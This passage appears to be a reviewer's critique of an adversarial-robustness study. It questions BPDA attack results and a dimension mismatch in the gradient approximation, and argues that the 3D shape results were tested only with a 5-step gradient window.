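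The BPDA results also need checking. Accuracy was 16.7% at a limit of 4/256 and 15.9% at 32/256, so raising the limit eightfold made almost no difference. No other attack brought accuracy below 77% at 4/256. BPDA may have found a much better direction, or the test may have damaged the pipeline in some other way. Running BPDA at a limit of zero would help distinguish these explanations, since accuracy should then return to 89.1%. The approximation also needs explaining, because an identity function alone cannot turn a gradient for 512 fitted numbers into one for an image's 784 pixels.

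The 3D shape results support much weaker conclusions. The 5-step window covers 1% of the steps, and Shor and colleagues ran neither the full gradient nor AutoAttack, citing memory, time and unstable gradients. Checkpointing would remove the memory problem. Since fitting one shape takes several seconds, a 100-iteration attack with the full gradient would probably take tens of minutes per shape, which is practical for a few dozen shapes. Until someone runs that test, the 3D results are evidence only about attacks with a 5-step window, not about white-box attacks in general.
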